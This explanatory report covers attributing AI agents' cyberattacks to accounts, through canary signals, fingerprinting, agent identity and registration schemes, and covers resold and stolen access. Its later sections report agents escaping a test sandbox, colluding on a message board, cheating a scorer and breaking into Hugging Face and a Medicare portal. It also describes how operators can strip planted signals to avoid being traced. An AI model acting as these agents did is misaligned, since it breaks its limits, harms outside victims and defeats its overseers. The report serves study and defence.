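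OpenAI already supports a hosted shell for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which lets the model run commands on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Customers can also connect the model to outside tool servers, so the hosted shell is optional. Requiring it would make work much harder for security testers, because much of that work happens inside private networks. A client would have to open its network to the provider's machines before the agent could start.

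## Tracing an agent's act back to an account

An engineer at the payment company notices the invented firm's agent probing her servers. Her records show only a server address, the pages requested and the times. Before anyone can sanction the firm, somebody has to link the probing to the account whose model calls produced it. The second premise of the deterrence argument requires this link, which is called attribution.

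### Two halves of the evidence

If the provider logged the call requesting the scan, it has the other half of the evidence, but it has no reason to single out this session from the others that night. Chocron and colleagues describe this as the observability gap. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the two companies found the link only when their separate investigations came together.

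Investigators can sometimes manage without the provider. They can find the hosting company from the server's address, and with a court order the police can learn who rents the server. An honest director would have rented it in the firm's name, but a dishonest one probably wouldn't, and then the provider's file might contain the only genuine name. Tracing through the provider therefore matters most when customers have hidden their identity everywhere else.

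Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods are good enough for individual incidents, and that human attackers leave the same gap in the evidence. But they expect agents to cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them. In each case, several organisations, each with its own permissions and delays, have to combine platform records, server logs and payment trails.

### Planting a signal

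They propose a protocol that joins the two halves using "canaries", distinctive signals that somebody places where the agent will read them.

1. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, works out what the agent is likely to read next and puts the signal there.
2. It records when the agent read the signal and sets a narrow window around that time, with some allowance for queues and clocks that disagree.
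3. It sends the signal and the window to each participating provider, which searches the sessions that were active in the window.
4. The provider ranks the sessions that match and looks up their accounts. It can warn or suspend a customer itself, or pass the result on for a legal investigation.

In the invented case, the payment company could add a made-up order number to a page that the agent keeps fetching. The firm's scaffold sends the page back to the model as a tool result, so the order number appears in the provider's log next to the firm's account. The provider searches its own log for the number, so the police do not see other customers' conversations. Ordinary customers do not have to register anything or reveal who they are.

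The signal has to come from outside because the account exists only in the provider's records. Watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text a model writes, could at best show which model wrote a message, not which of the provider's customers asked for it.

The simplest canary is a random code, but a phone agent may mishear it, and a scaffold that summarises long pages may leave it out. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested signals carried by the meaning or style of the content, such as a caller's mood combined with the way she frames her problem. Many callers are angry, so one such property isn't enough to identify anyone. Instead, the authority secretly picks several from a longer list, and the provider counts a session as a match if it finds enough of them.

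The authority also has to reach the agent while it is still active. This is easy with a scammer's chatbot, which answers anyone who writes to it. It is harder with an agent that chooses its own targets, because the authority must guess where the agent will go next. A wrong guess leaves the agent untraced, though it doesn't implicate anyone. If the payment company discovers a theft a month later, it is too late to plant anything, but investigators could still ask the provider to search for a distinctive string that the agent happened to read at the time, such as the address of an obscure internal page.

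### What the tests found

Random codes worked almost perfectly when the operator (the customer, in these tests) did not interfere. The researchers recovered every code they planted in a conversation or a server's response. Some codes on web pages disappeared when software extracted the text, depending on where they were on the page.

They tested the signals carried by meaning in three settings. For conversations, a small language model wrote 200,000 exchanges of twelve turns each. For web agents, they used 10,000 real pages for planting signals and about 200,000 others as unmarked comparisons. For cyber agents, a small model with nine billion parameters tried to solve fifteen purpose-built hacking puzzles. The table gives the results with five signals per session. The informed operator knew the full list of possible signals, but not which five the authority had picked, and rewrote what its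 agent read to remove the signals.

| Setting | Found, no interference | Found after general rephrasing | Found against an informed operator | False matches among unmarked sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber agents | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The informed operator defeated the method in most conversations but hardly affected it on web pages. Chocron and colleagues say this is because a web page repeats its purpose in its headings, menus and text, while a short conversation may express a property only once.

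Interference also harmed the operator's own work. With nine signals per conversation instead of five, the provider still found 84.7% of the marked conversations against an informed operator. The rewritten messages were about twice as long and had lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers. In separate runs of the hacking puzzles, interference cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. These losses were measured in different settings from those in the table, so they don't show how much an operator would lose by bringing recovery down to 19.2%.

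The tests are good evidence that the signals can survive ordinary processing, but much weaker evidence about what would happen in a company's actual logs. No live provider took part. The conversations were synthetic, and real scam victims may write less predictably. The marked examples in the web and cyber settings were longer than the unmarked ones, and the extra text may have made detection easier. The cyber false-match rate rests on only 150 unmarked sessions, so one more match would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

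### One right account among 1,500

Even with a recovery rate of 96.4%, a matching account can be very unlikely to be the right one. Suppose that 100,000 sessions, each from a different account, were active at the provider when a scammer's agent read the signal, and that one of them was the scammer's. At the setting in the table, the provider would probably find that session, but a false-match rate of 1.5% would also give it about 1,500 innocent accounts. Each matching account would have roughly a 1 in 1,560 chance of being the scammer's.

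Chocron and colleagues reduced the false-match rate for conversations to 0.20% by planting nine signals and requiring six of them. That rate would still match 200 innocent accounts. Recovery at this setting was 79.0%, so the provider would now miss the right account about a fifth of the time. On web pages, the 10.6% rate in the table would produce 10,600 false matches. Requiring all five signals reduced the rate to 2.0%, but recovery fell to 86.3%.

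Verified names do not help the provider choose between the accounts on such a list. The provider might hold 1,500 genuine passports and still not know which one belongs to the scammer. Chocron and colleagues intend the list as a starting point for an abuse team, and they want providers to set thresholds according to how much a false match would harm the person accused.

Narrowing the window would shorten the list. If only 1,000 sessions were active, 1.5% would be 15 accounts, which a team could review in a day. Repeating the test with newly chosen signals would also help. If false matches were independent, about 22 of the 1,500 innocent accounts would match a second time, and probably none a third time. The right account would match all three times in about 90% of cases. In practice, false matches would be less independent, since a customer whose conversations naturally contain many angry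 callers would keep matching. Repeating the test would also require the agent to keep coming back.

A random code avoids the problem almost entirely, because practically no innocent session would contain it. Long lists of suspects therefore arise mainly when the operator is trying to hide, which is when deterrence depends most on tracing.

### When there is nothing to search

The method assumes that the provider has kept the text its customers sent. Under zero data retention, the provider has nothing to search when a request arrives the next morning. Its billing records would presumably still show which accounts were active at three o'clock, but not what any of them had read. It could have the director's passport on file and no way to connect it to the attack. If the authority told the provider about the signal in advance, it could search calls as they pass through, but that would work only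 for attacks that somebody already expected.

Logs that expire after 30 days cause a milder version of the same problem, because many victims notice a theft later than that. Storage that the customer controls creates another difficulty, because the protocol requires the provider to keep each request secret from the customer. This is harder if the only copy of the transcript is in the customer's own cloud account.

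The protocol also assumes that the log groups calls into sessions, which Anthropic could not reliably do for its API customers. A random code can be matched from a single call, but five signals spread over several calls might not be enough for a match if the provider could not tell that the calls belonged together.

An operator that runs a downloaded model on its own machines has no provider account to trace, and Chocron and colleagues leave this case out of scope. An agent using an open model that someone else hosts can still be traced through the hosting service, which has accounts and possibly logs. For agents that no provider serves, Chan and colleagues suggest that the companies supplying the computing hardware could help oversee large deployments. Those companies would know who rents the machines but probably little about what the model is doing.

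Even when the agent uses a provider, the victim may not know which one. If the authority asked five providers with 100,000 active sessions each, it would get about 7,500 false matches instead of the 1,500 it would get from one. A website may be able to narrow down the provider by itself. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) showed that a site can identify the model behind an agent by replacing the usual test for telling humans from bots with multiple-choice questions that have no right answer. Asked 20 times to choose an African animal, GPT-5.6 Luna always chose the giraffe, Kimi K2.6 always chose the lion, and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the elephant 18 times. With ten questions, the method identified the correct model out of 25 an average of 99.0% of the time.

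Yan and colleagues present this as an attack, because a hostile site could use it to tailor its tricks to a particular model. An investigator could use it to decide which provider to contact first. But it identifies only the model, which thousands of customers may use, and several companies may host the same open model.

### Agents that identify themselves

Agents could instead carry something that identifies them before anything goes wrong. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers as one of three ways to see more of what agents do. An identifier could be a tag on each request that shows a website which agent sent it. The other two ways were real-time monitoring, by the company that serves the agent or by the services it uses, and activity logs that either side could consult after an incident. Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption, because they thought the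 measures' effects on privacy and the concentration of power still needed study.

If the firm is honest, an identifier would let the engineer look up the agent at three in the morning, find a telephone number and have the run stopped within minutes. But somebody has to keep a record that connects the identifier to a person, and the website has to check that the identifier is genuine.

Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for signed web requests, the operator of an automated client signs each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature against the matching public key. The signature can be traced to whoever published the key, which may be the company that makes the agent rather than the customer who sent it out. The signature also does not show that the request is permitted. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) similarly notes that the credentials companies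 already issue to running programs prove that a trusted program is making the request, but do not guarantee what the program will do next.

"Know your agent" products add a check on who is behind an agent, modelled on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. Otsuka and colleagues describe one from Vouched, which extends this verification to software, and one from HUMAN Security, which helps a website decide whether a visiting bot is an authorised agent. Products in this market use incompatible credentials and different delegation rules, so a website that accepts one product's credentials may learn nothing from another's.

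*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists "know your agent" among the tools that could keep an identifiable person or institution accountable for an agent's payments. Institutions in conventional finance can require it, because an agent cannot become a counterparty there without account opening and customer checks. On public blockchains, a program can already hold a wallet and trade without these steps.

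Delegation makes all these schemes less precise. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which then retrieves sensitive data from an outside service. The log records the second agent's request but not who started the task. Many companies do not distinguish even their own agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat each agent as having its own identity. If the invented firm used one key for its nightly tests, invoices and customer service, the director would still have to work out which program had done the probing after it was traced to that key.

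### Registration

Governments could make identification more uniform by registering agents, and China has gone furthest towards this. In July 2026 it presented seven national standards for connecting agents, which cover identity codes among other things, and issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries (Lin and Zhang, 2026, *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*). An earlier South China Morning Post article, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026), described the framework's aims as lower costs and better security for businesses.

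*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a Chinese national system for linking agents to people, with a launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. The system has to trace an act to an agent, and then the agent to a legally responsible person or organisation.

For the first link, each agent uses its own key to prove on each call that a verified person or organisation stands behind it, and services that require this proof keep a record of it. For the second, an individual verifies her identity once with the Ministry of Public Security, which gives the State Information Center only a reference number. The center records which agents belong to that number but does not learn her name. To trace an agent, a legal authority has to compel the center to hand over the number and then the ministry to identify the person it belongs to. Neither agency can trace the agent alone, although both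 belong to the same state.

Using the system is voluntary, and each service decides whether to demand the proof. Agents that a parent agent creates can share its key, and a trace then cannot distinguish them. People from organisations involved in the system wrote the description before launch, and it contains no measurements.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes compulsory registration through a new kind of company, the A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. A public registry would list each A-corp's keys. An agent would sign each significant act with one of these keys, and a business could check the signature in a fraction of a second. Ordinary transactions could leave out the owner's name, just as a shop can accept a bank card without learning who the customer is.

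"Thin" identity links an AI's act to a human, and is the kind that bears on the customer. "Thick" identity separates one AI agent from another so that the law can sanction the agent itself. Victims could sue the A-corp, but if it had hardly any money, it would be another defendant from whom they could collect little, unless a court held its owners personally liable for leaving it without enough capital.

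Arbel and colleagues think that voluntary registration would not be enough. Some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with, and a few would prefer that nobody knew. Agents can lie about whom they represent. Most importantly, the victim of an accident or an attack never chose to deal with the agent, so had no chance to ask for its credentials. They want the law to require agents that take economically significant actions to register, and to require businesses to check them. A lighter version would cover only fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

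| Method | Who has to cooperate | Where the trail leads |
|---|---|---|
| Planted signal and log search | An authorised party and every provider that may host the model | An account, usually among false matches if the operator is hiding |
| Multiple-choice test | Only the website | A model |
| Agent identifier | Whoever runs the agent, and the services that read the identifier | An agent, and a person if somebody keeps a record |
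| Real-time monitoring | The provider, or the service the agent uses | An account on the system of whoever is monitoring |
| Activity logs | Whoever holds the logs | An agent or an account, often without the person who started the task |
| Signed requests | The operator that signs and the website that checks | The holder of the key, often a company |
| "Know your agent" product | The operator, the vendor and the services that accept its checks | An agent, and the person or company the vendor verified |
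| China's linking system | The agent's owner, the service, two agencies and a legal authority | A person or organisation |
| Compulsory A-corp registration | Legislators, the agents' owners and the businesses that check | A human owner |

The payment company's login page is open to the public, so it has to accept visitors who present no credentials. A signature would help the engineer find an honest firm whose agent had misbehaved, but a director who planned to steal customer records would leave the agent unregistered and have it visit as an ordinary browser would. The engineer would then have only a server address and a time. Registration could still keep such an agent out of services that refuse unregistered visitors, such as a bank's payment interface. To find the agent's owner, investigators would have to trace the rented server or search the provider's logs.

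## When the verified customer is not the user

Suppose the provider searches its logs for the payment company and finds one matching account, verified in the director's name. The third premise of the deterrence argument is that the person named built or started the agent, but in four situations somebody else did.

| Situation | Whose name the provider has | Who controls the agent | What the named person knows |
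|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody opened the account under a false identity | An invented person, or a real one whose documents somebody borrowed or bought | Whoever opened the account | Nothing, if she exists |
| A thief copied a key or took over a login | The customer's | The thief | Nothing, until an alert or a bill arrives |
| The customer resold access without permission | The reseller's, if it is genuine | The buyer | That strangers use the account, and possibly every prompt they send |
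| The customer runs a lawful product with users of its own | The customer's | The downstream user, within the limits of the customer's scaffold | Whatever the product logs |

False, stolen and resold accounts often occur together, because resellers need a supply of accounts and can get them using false names or stolen keys. Lawful products are probably far more common than any of these, and they involve no deception.

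### The market in resold access

Okta, which sells login software, found more than half a dozen services offering cheap access to AI models on underground forums and messaging apps, and believes these are a fraction of the total. Sellers typically offered 70 to 90% off subscription prices. The operators of one service, which resold Claude, had left its status page open to the public, and it showed 881 users, 872 of them active. A second service had fewer than 1,000 users.

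Both services said their prices were so low because they used the free credits that cloud companies and AI developers give to new accounts and startups. The Claude reseller said it pooled many such accounts and sent each request through one of them, without telling the buyer which. It charged 5 to 15% of the official price per token, the short piece of text by which providers bill.

These user counts are probably a poor guide to the size of the whole market. Many buyers are in China, where the leading American companies do not sell their models, and Okta thinks the Chinese-language services are more numerous and much larger than the English-language ones. The blog ChinaTalk, which Okta cites, has investigated these services, known as "relay stations". It reported that customers' prompts are an important source of extra income for the resellers, who can read everything that passes through.

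People who want to hide usually have to pay extra, but someone who buys access to another customer's verified account stays hidden and saves money. If she pays in cryptocurrency, the chance that the account leads to her is close to zero, however carefully the provider has checked its customers. Verification can therefore raise the average chance of identifying a customer while hardly affecting the people who most want to avoid being identified.

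Buyers do take risks. The reseller may leak their prompts, the provider may close the accounts in the middle of a job, and the model may not be the one they paid for. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of unofficial services that advertised well-known models, in which 45.83% failed a test of whether the model was the one advertised. The paper describes this figure in one place as a share of the checks and in another as a share of the services. Eleven failures out of 24 would give this percentage, so the sample may have been small. If the rate is even roughly right, some would-be attackers are paying for a strong model and getting a weaker one.

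Okta's examples also involved general models such as Claude Opus 4.8, not the specialised cyber models. They show leaks of ordinary access, which are less worrying than leaks of trusted access would be. A customer with trusted access also has more to lose by reselling it.

Okta reported its findings to Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Cloudflare. Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services for websites, put a phishing warning in front of the Claude reseller's site, but by 16 July 2026 it had declined to act against another address that the same service used.

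### Twenty-four thousand false accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers to copy its abilities, a practice called distillation. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. That is few enough for many of the accounts to look like ordinary customers if examined one at a time. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other people.

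Closing accounts did little to stop such a network, because it opened new ones. Anthropic nevertheless said it had traced some of the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, using data attached to the requests. A false name does not always protect the person behind it. But Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to investigate a campaign of this size, and would be unlikely to make the same effort for a single incident involving one security firm.

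The case is weak evidence about how well identity checks work. According to Okta, Anthropic did not say until April 2026 that it would ask some new accounts for a government ID and a live selfie. Most of the fraudulent accounts had presumably never faced such a check. Anthropic responded to the campaign by tightening verification for educational accounts, startups and security research programmes, the routes fraudsters had exploited most. A false identity is worth more on these routes because they offer cheaper or looser access than an ordinary account, and trusted access has the same problem.

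Okta's logs from an AI video company, running to July 2026, showed more than 105,000 automated attempts to register from only 251 internet addresses. One vendor offered a ready-made account with the company for $40, claiming that it would last longer than a hacked one. The offer was a scam, but the claim is plausible, because a hacked account has a real owner who may notice and complain.

### Stolen keys and Microsoft's lawsuit

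When a thief uses a stolen key, the provider has still identified its customer correctly, and that customer has done nothing wrong except perhaps fail to protect the key. In July 2024 Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, discovered that a group was using keys stolen from those customers. The group resold the access along with tools for getting around the models' safeguards, and buyers used it to make harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities.

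Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia that December, and the court let it seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had identified two more people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

None of the six was the customer whose key was used to make the calls. Microsoft's customer files could only have led it to the victims, so it had to find the six by other means, which took about seven months. The case probably gives other resellers some reason to worry, at least in countries that cooperate with American courts. The buyers had much less to fear, since Microsoft's lawsuit concentrated on the people who built and sold the service.

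If a thief uses a stolen key, the honest director could lose her firm's access, because OpenAI's contract for trusted access makes the customer responsible for everything done with its credentials. That gives her a reason to protect the key, though it doesn't deter the thief. Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with short-lived tokens, so that a copied one soon stops working. Okta sells such a system, but the same reasoning applies to other vendors' systems.

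### The hardware key requirement

OpenAI now requires individual members of its trusted access programme to log in with a hardware-backed passkey. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key and, at each login, sends a new challenge that only the private key can sign. The user never types a secret, so an attacker can't steal one with a fake login page. With a hardware-backed passkey, the private key stays inside a small physical device and nobody can copy it out.

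Published start dates for the login requirement differ because OpenAI changed it. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced in April that individual members would need stronger logins from 1 June, and it allowed passkeys stored in software. In July OpenAI announced a stricter rule requiring hardware-backed passkeys from 1 September. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, Biometric Update's report and an older version of OpenAI's help article all give that date. The current version of the help article gives existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to comply and keep their access. OpenAI probably postponed the deadline by a month, so the later date applied to existing members.

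Yubico, which makes the security keys OpenAI offers at a discount, was still making them available in more countries in September. *Yubico expands OpenAI security key bundle to 10 more countries* (Jadhav, 2026) lists Australia, Japan, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates among the additions.

A passkey on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager does not meet the login requirement. Individual members with Blue access must comply even if they belong to a company's workspace. OpenAI has also removed account recovery by email and text message, which thieves often exploit. A member who loses all her devices needs a saved recovery key and must then wait 48 hours.

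The rule therefore addresses only one of the four situations, theft, and only when it involves an individual's login. Someone with a borrowed passport can still buy a security key. A reseller can no longer just send buyers a password, but can log in with the key and pass on the buyers' requests. The rule does not affect lawful products, because a product's users never log in to OpenAI.

An API key is still only a string of characters, so a thief can also bypass the login by copying one. OpenAI documents the security key as a way to sign in, not as something a person must touch before each agent call. In April, OpenAI let organisations attest that their own single sign-on resisted phishing instead of using security keys. The IP allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber protects better against copied API keys.

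Okta wants AI companies to require passkeys from everyone at sign-up, and reports that it has not yet seen a passkey used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. That may be partly because few services require one. Okta accepts that passkeys will not stop a determined person, but expects them to make automated registration too expensive for resellers. However, one physical key can normally hold credentials for many accounts, so each additional false account could still be cheap.

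### Lawful products and their users

In the invented firm's dashboard, a client's employee can ask the agent to retest a page. The provider has a contract with the firm but not with her, so it cannot hold her to its terms. The contract requires the firm to keep its users within the provider's rules, and the firm does this by putting similar rules into its agreement with the client. If she misuses the dashboard, the provider can put pressure on the firm, the firm can put pressure on the client, and the client can discipline her. At each step, somebody has to notice the problem and be willing to upset a paying customer or an employee.

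Providers can improve on this without learning users' names. Each request to OpenAI's or Anthropic's interface has an optional field for an end-user identifier, a label that the customer assigns to one user and reuses for all of that user's requests. Both companies ask customers to send an opaque value instead of a name or email address. A customer might use a hash, a code computed from the email address that doesn't reveal the address to someone reading it. The customer keeps the list that matches labels to people.

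If the employee's requests start to look like preparation for a break-in, the provider can give the firm the label, and the firm can look up who she is. The police could get her name from the firm in the same way. The provider's own file on her would contain only the label and her requests.

Labels also help the provider notice the misuse. Fifteen questions about intrusion in one evening may be a warning sign if one person asked them, but in a product with 10,000 users they could easily come from fifteen people with unrelated problems. Without labels, the provider sees only that they all came from one customer.

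The weakness of the labels that identify users is that the customer makes them up, so a dishonest customer can send any labels it likes. If the customer bases labels on email addresses without checking identities, a banned user can register again with a new address and get a new label. The same person also has different labels in different products, so the provider can't tell that someone it blocked in a coding assistant has moved to a customer service tool.

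OpenAI is willing to suspend a single labelled user, which lets it respond proportionately to an offence. The alternative, closing the customer's whole account, would be hard to use against a product with 100,000 innocent users, and a large customer knows this. The threat of closure is more credible against a firm of a dozen people, because OpenAI would hardly notice losing it.

### Cloud platforms and shared keys

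Some customers have no account with the company that made the model. A business that uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, has its account with Amazon, so Amazon holds its name and payment details. Anthropic may know nothing about the business unless Amazon shares those details. Okta thinks the Claude reseller it investigated probably got its access through fraudulent registrations on Bedrock. If so, even checking the identity of every direct Anthropic customer would have missed the accounts the reseller used.

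Approval for cyber models can extend to a cloud platform. OpenAI lists separate Bedrock names for its Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (GPT-5.6-Cyber) models, but none for GPT-6 Cyber. An earlier specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was not generally available through cloud companies, and OpenAI told customers who needed to use it that way to talk to their account team. This caution makes sense because another company's platform adds a second set of records and a second team that has to respond to abuse.

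A similar problem arises inside a company when its staff and programs share an API key. The provider sees one customer, and the employer may not be able to tell which employee made a request. Max Baumgarten, a security engineer at the logistics company Flexport, says shared keys make it "almost impossible to tell who is using an AI service". *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics* (Lu, Johnson and Kumar) describes how Cloudflare sends all of a company's model calls through one gateway. Employees log in with their normal work accounts, and the gateway adds a verified user ID to the log entry for each request.

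Cloudflare also uses these records to look for accounts that depart from their usual behavior. It raises an alert when a session costs more than twice the account's 95th-percentile session cost over the previous 30 days and is also among the most expensive 1% across the company. The second condition prevents alerts over trivial sums. In Cloudflare's own traffic, the 1% threshold was $200, so an agent that always spent $5 and suddenly spent $50 would not trigger an alert, although Lu and colleagues use that same jump to explain why a single fixed limit is not enough.

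For the invented firm, such a system would identify the nightly program as the source of the calls if the program had its own identity. It probably wouldn't react when the agent moved from the online shop to the payment company, because scanning one server costs about as much as scanning another. Lu and colleagues say the product does not judge intent or block anyone. The user IDs also stay in the employer's logs, so the provider would still depend on the employer to say who was responsible.

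### Why OpenAI bans downstream use of Daybreak

For its loosened cyber models, OpenAI bars approved customers from reselling Daybreak access, relaying other people's requests to it, embedding it in a product or opening it to outside users in any other way. It does not rely on labels or on contracts that pass duties down. A company that already serves its own customers through OpenAI's API must limit Daybreak to projects that only its own staff use.

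Companies that want to sell the capability have to join the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. When OpenAI started it in June 2026, participants could use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in their security products, but only they had direct access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. The August expansion kept that restriction. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) names sixteen companies, including nine security and services firms and seven technology partners such as Cisco and Cloudflare.

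OpenAI offers partners two arrangements. Under managed services, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the client receives the result. Under product integrations, the partner builds approved capabilities into "bounded product workflows and curated outputs", and OpenAI's engineers help build and check the safeguards before launch.

Even a bank with billions in assets is not allowed to open Daybreak to its clients, so OpenAI seems to accept that it learns little about a customer's own users by approving the customer. It could have let approved companies serve whomever they liked and held them responsible, much as it does with ordinary models. Its trusted access contract already requires the customer to cover OpenAI's losses, but OpenAI apparently does not regard that liability as enough.

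OpenAI may also have made the rule because it wants to choose who sells its most valuable models, or because a flat ban is easier to explain than a set of conditions. Some accountability also passes through the partner programme, because OpenAI still relies on partners to control what their clients can do. But neither arrangement requires OpenAI to know the client's staff.

Managed services largely restore the third premise. If the partner's consultant runs the agent, the account can be traced to the partner, which can identify her. Product integrations restore less of it, because a downstream user may start the run. Their safety comes from restricting what that user can ask for. Whoever she is, an employee who can only press a button to retest her own company's login page can do much less damage than one who can type any instruction.

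How well this works depends on the partner. Help Net Security notes that no fixed set of safeguards applies everywhere, and the client's contract determines which ones it gets. The payment company has no say in that contract. The programme may also matter to many more organisations in future, since OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services. Organisations with few security staff may well depend on partners.

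### How OpenAI would notice a breach

Suppose the invented firm has Daybreak approval for internal work and secretly connects its client dashboard to Daybreak. The calls come from an approved project, use the right key and originate from a server on the allowlist, so they pass those checks. OpenAI might notice that a company of a dozen people appears to be testing forty unrelated businesses, but a firm with three clients could pass for one that owns a few websites.

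Someone outside the firm may well be the first to notice. A business that sells access has to find buyers, so OpenAI could learn of the breach from the firm's advertising, a rival, a former employee or a client who mentions the model to someone who reports it. Okta found its resellers through their advertisements.

OpenAI could also have an investigator buy the product, type a random code into its dashboard, and then watch OpenAI's traffic for that code, as in the canary protocol of Chocron and colleagues. One purchase would probably expose a firm that uses only one account.

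Exposing a pool of accounts would take more effort. If a reseller spread requests randomly over 500 accounts, about 1,500 test messages would expose some 475 of them, which would cost little at resellers' prices. Closing these all at once would hurt the reseller more than closing them one by one, though the reseller could start collecting new ones the same day. The provider would still not know who the buyers are, because only the reseller can match a prompt to the person who paid for it.

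## When the agent does what its customer did not ask

The honest director of the invented firm wants her agent to stay off the payment company's servers. Even if the provider has verified her, nobody has stolen the firm's key and no client's employee started the run, the deterrence argument still needs its fifth premise, that she can control the agent. But in 2026, AI developers lost control of agents that ran on the developers' own models, scaffolds and computers.

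### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks and ran in an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI wrote in an update to its first statement that the agents also used other people's accounts on four outside services.

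OpenAI let outsiders examine what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

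The cheating centred on the hardest tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The invented firm could put its agent in a similar position by accident. If a client's website has no weaknesses, an agent told to find one will run out of permitted places to look and could move on to the payment company that the site links to.

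Stating the limits more clearly might not have been enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the written reasoning of an agent that recognized the user had asked for an attack on the test's target, not on Hugging Face. The agent paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the same message board and refused to join in.

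The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They were not paid, but they used its models for free. They had about 1,300 transcripts, so many that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, though the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded, so the evidence that it has since become more careful comes mostly from OpenAI.

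### How OpenAI learned that it was the attacker

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days and told the police and the public. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company still did not know which model had powered the attack. It could have been a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or one the attacker had downloaded.

OpenAI had been getting warning signals since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several and failed to act on them.

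| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | Nobody made the significance clear to the leaders who later handled the security response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning, and staff traced it to the test | The on-call team advised that the test could continue |
| 4 to 5 July | Agents overloaded an internal server, and staff found that they had taken administrator control of it | It took the server offline, removed the agents' credentials and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
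| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | It began to investigate and to stop the tests |

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The companies realised only then, nine days after the intrusion began, that they were probably investigating the same incident.

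The discovery depended partly on luck. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to learn that it was responsible. Tracing methods, such as planting a signal for providers to search for, would have been of little use at OpenAI unless someone thought to search the internal test logs.

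The provider's safeguards also hindered the victim. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It used an openly available model on its own computers instead. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. The attacking agents, however, had been running with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure what they could do.

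### Eighty-four days in Australia

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had given an internal agent a more ordinary task, researching medical spending. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

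Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the breach. OpenAI recorded it internally by 12 August, while reviewing billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. It did not tell the agency until 10 September, 29 days later and 84 days after the breach, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

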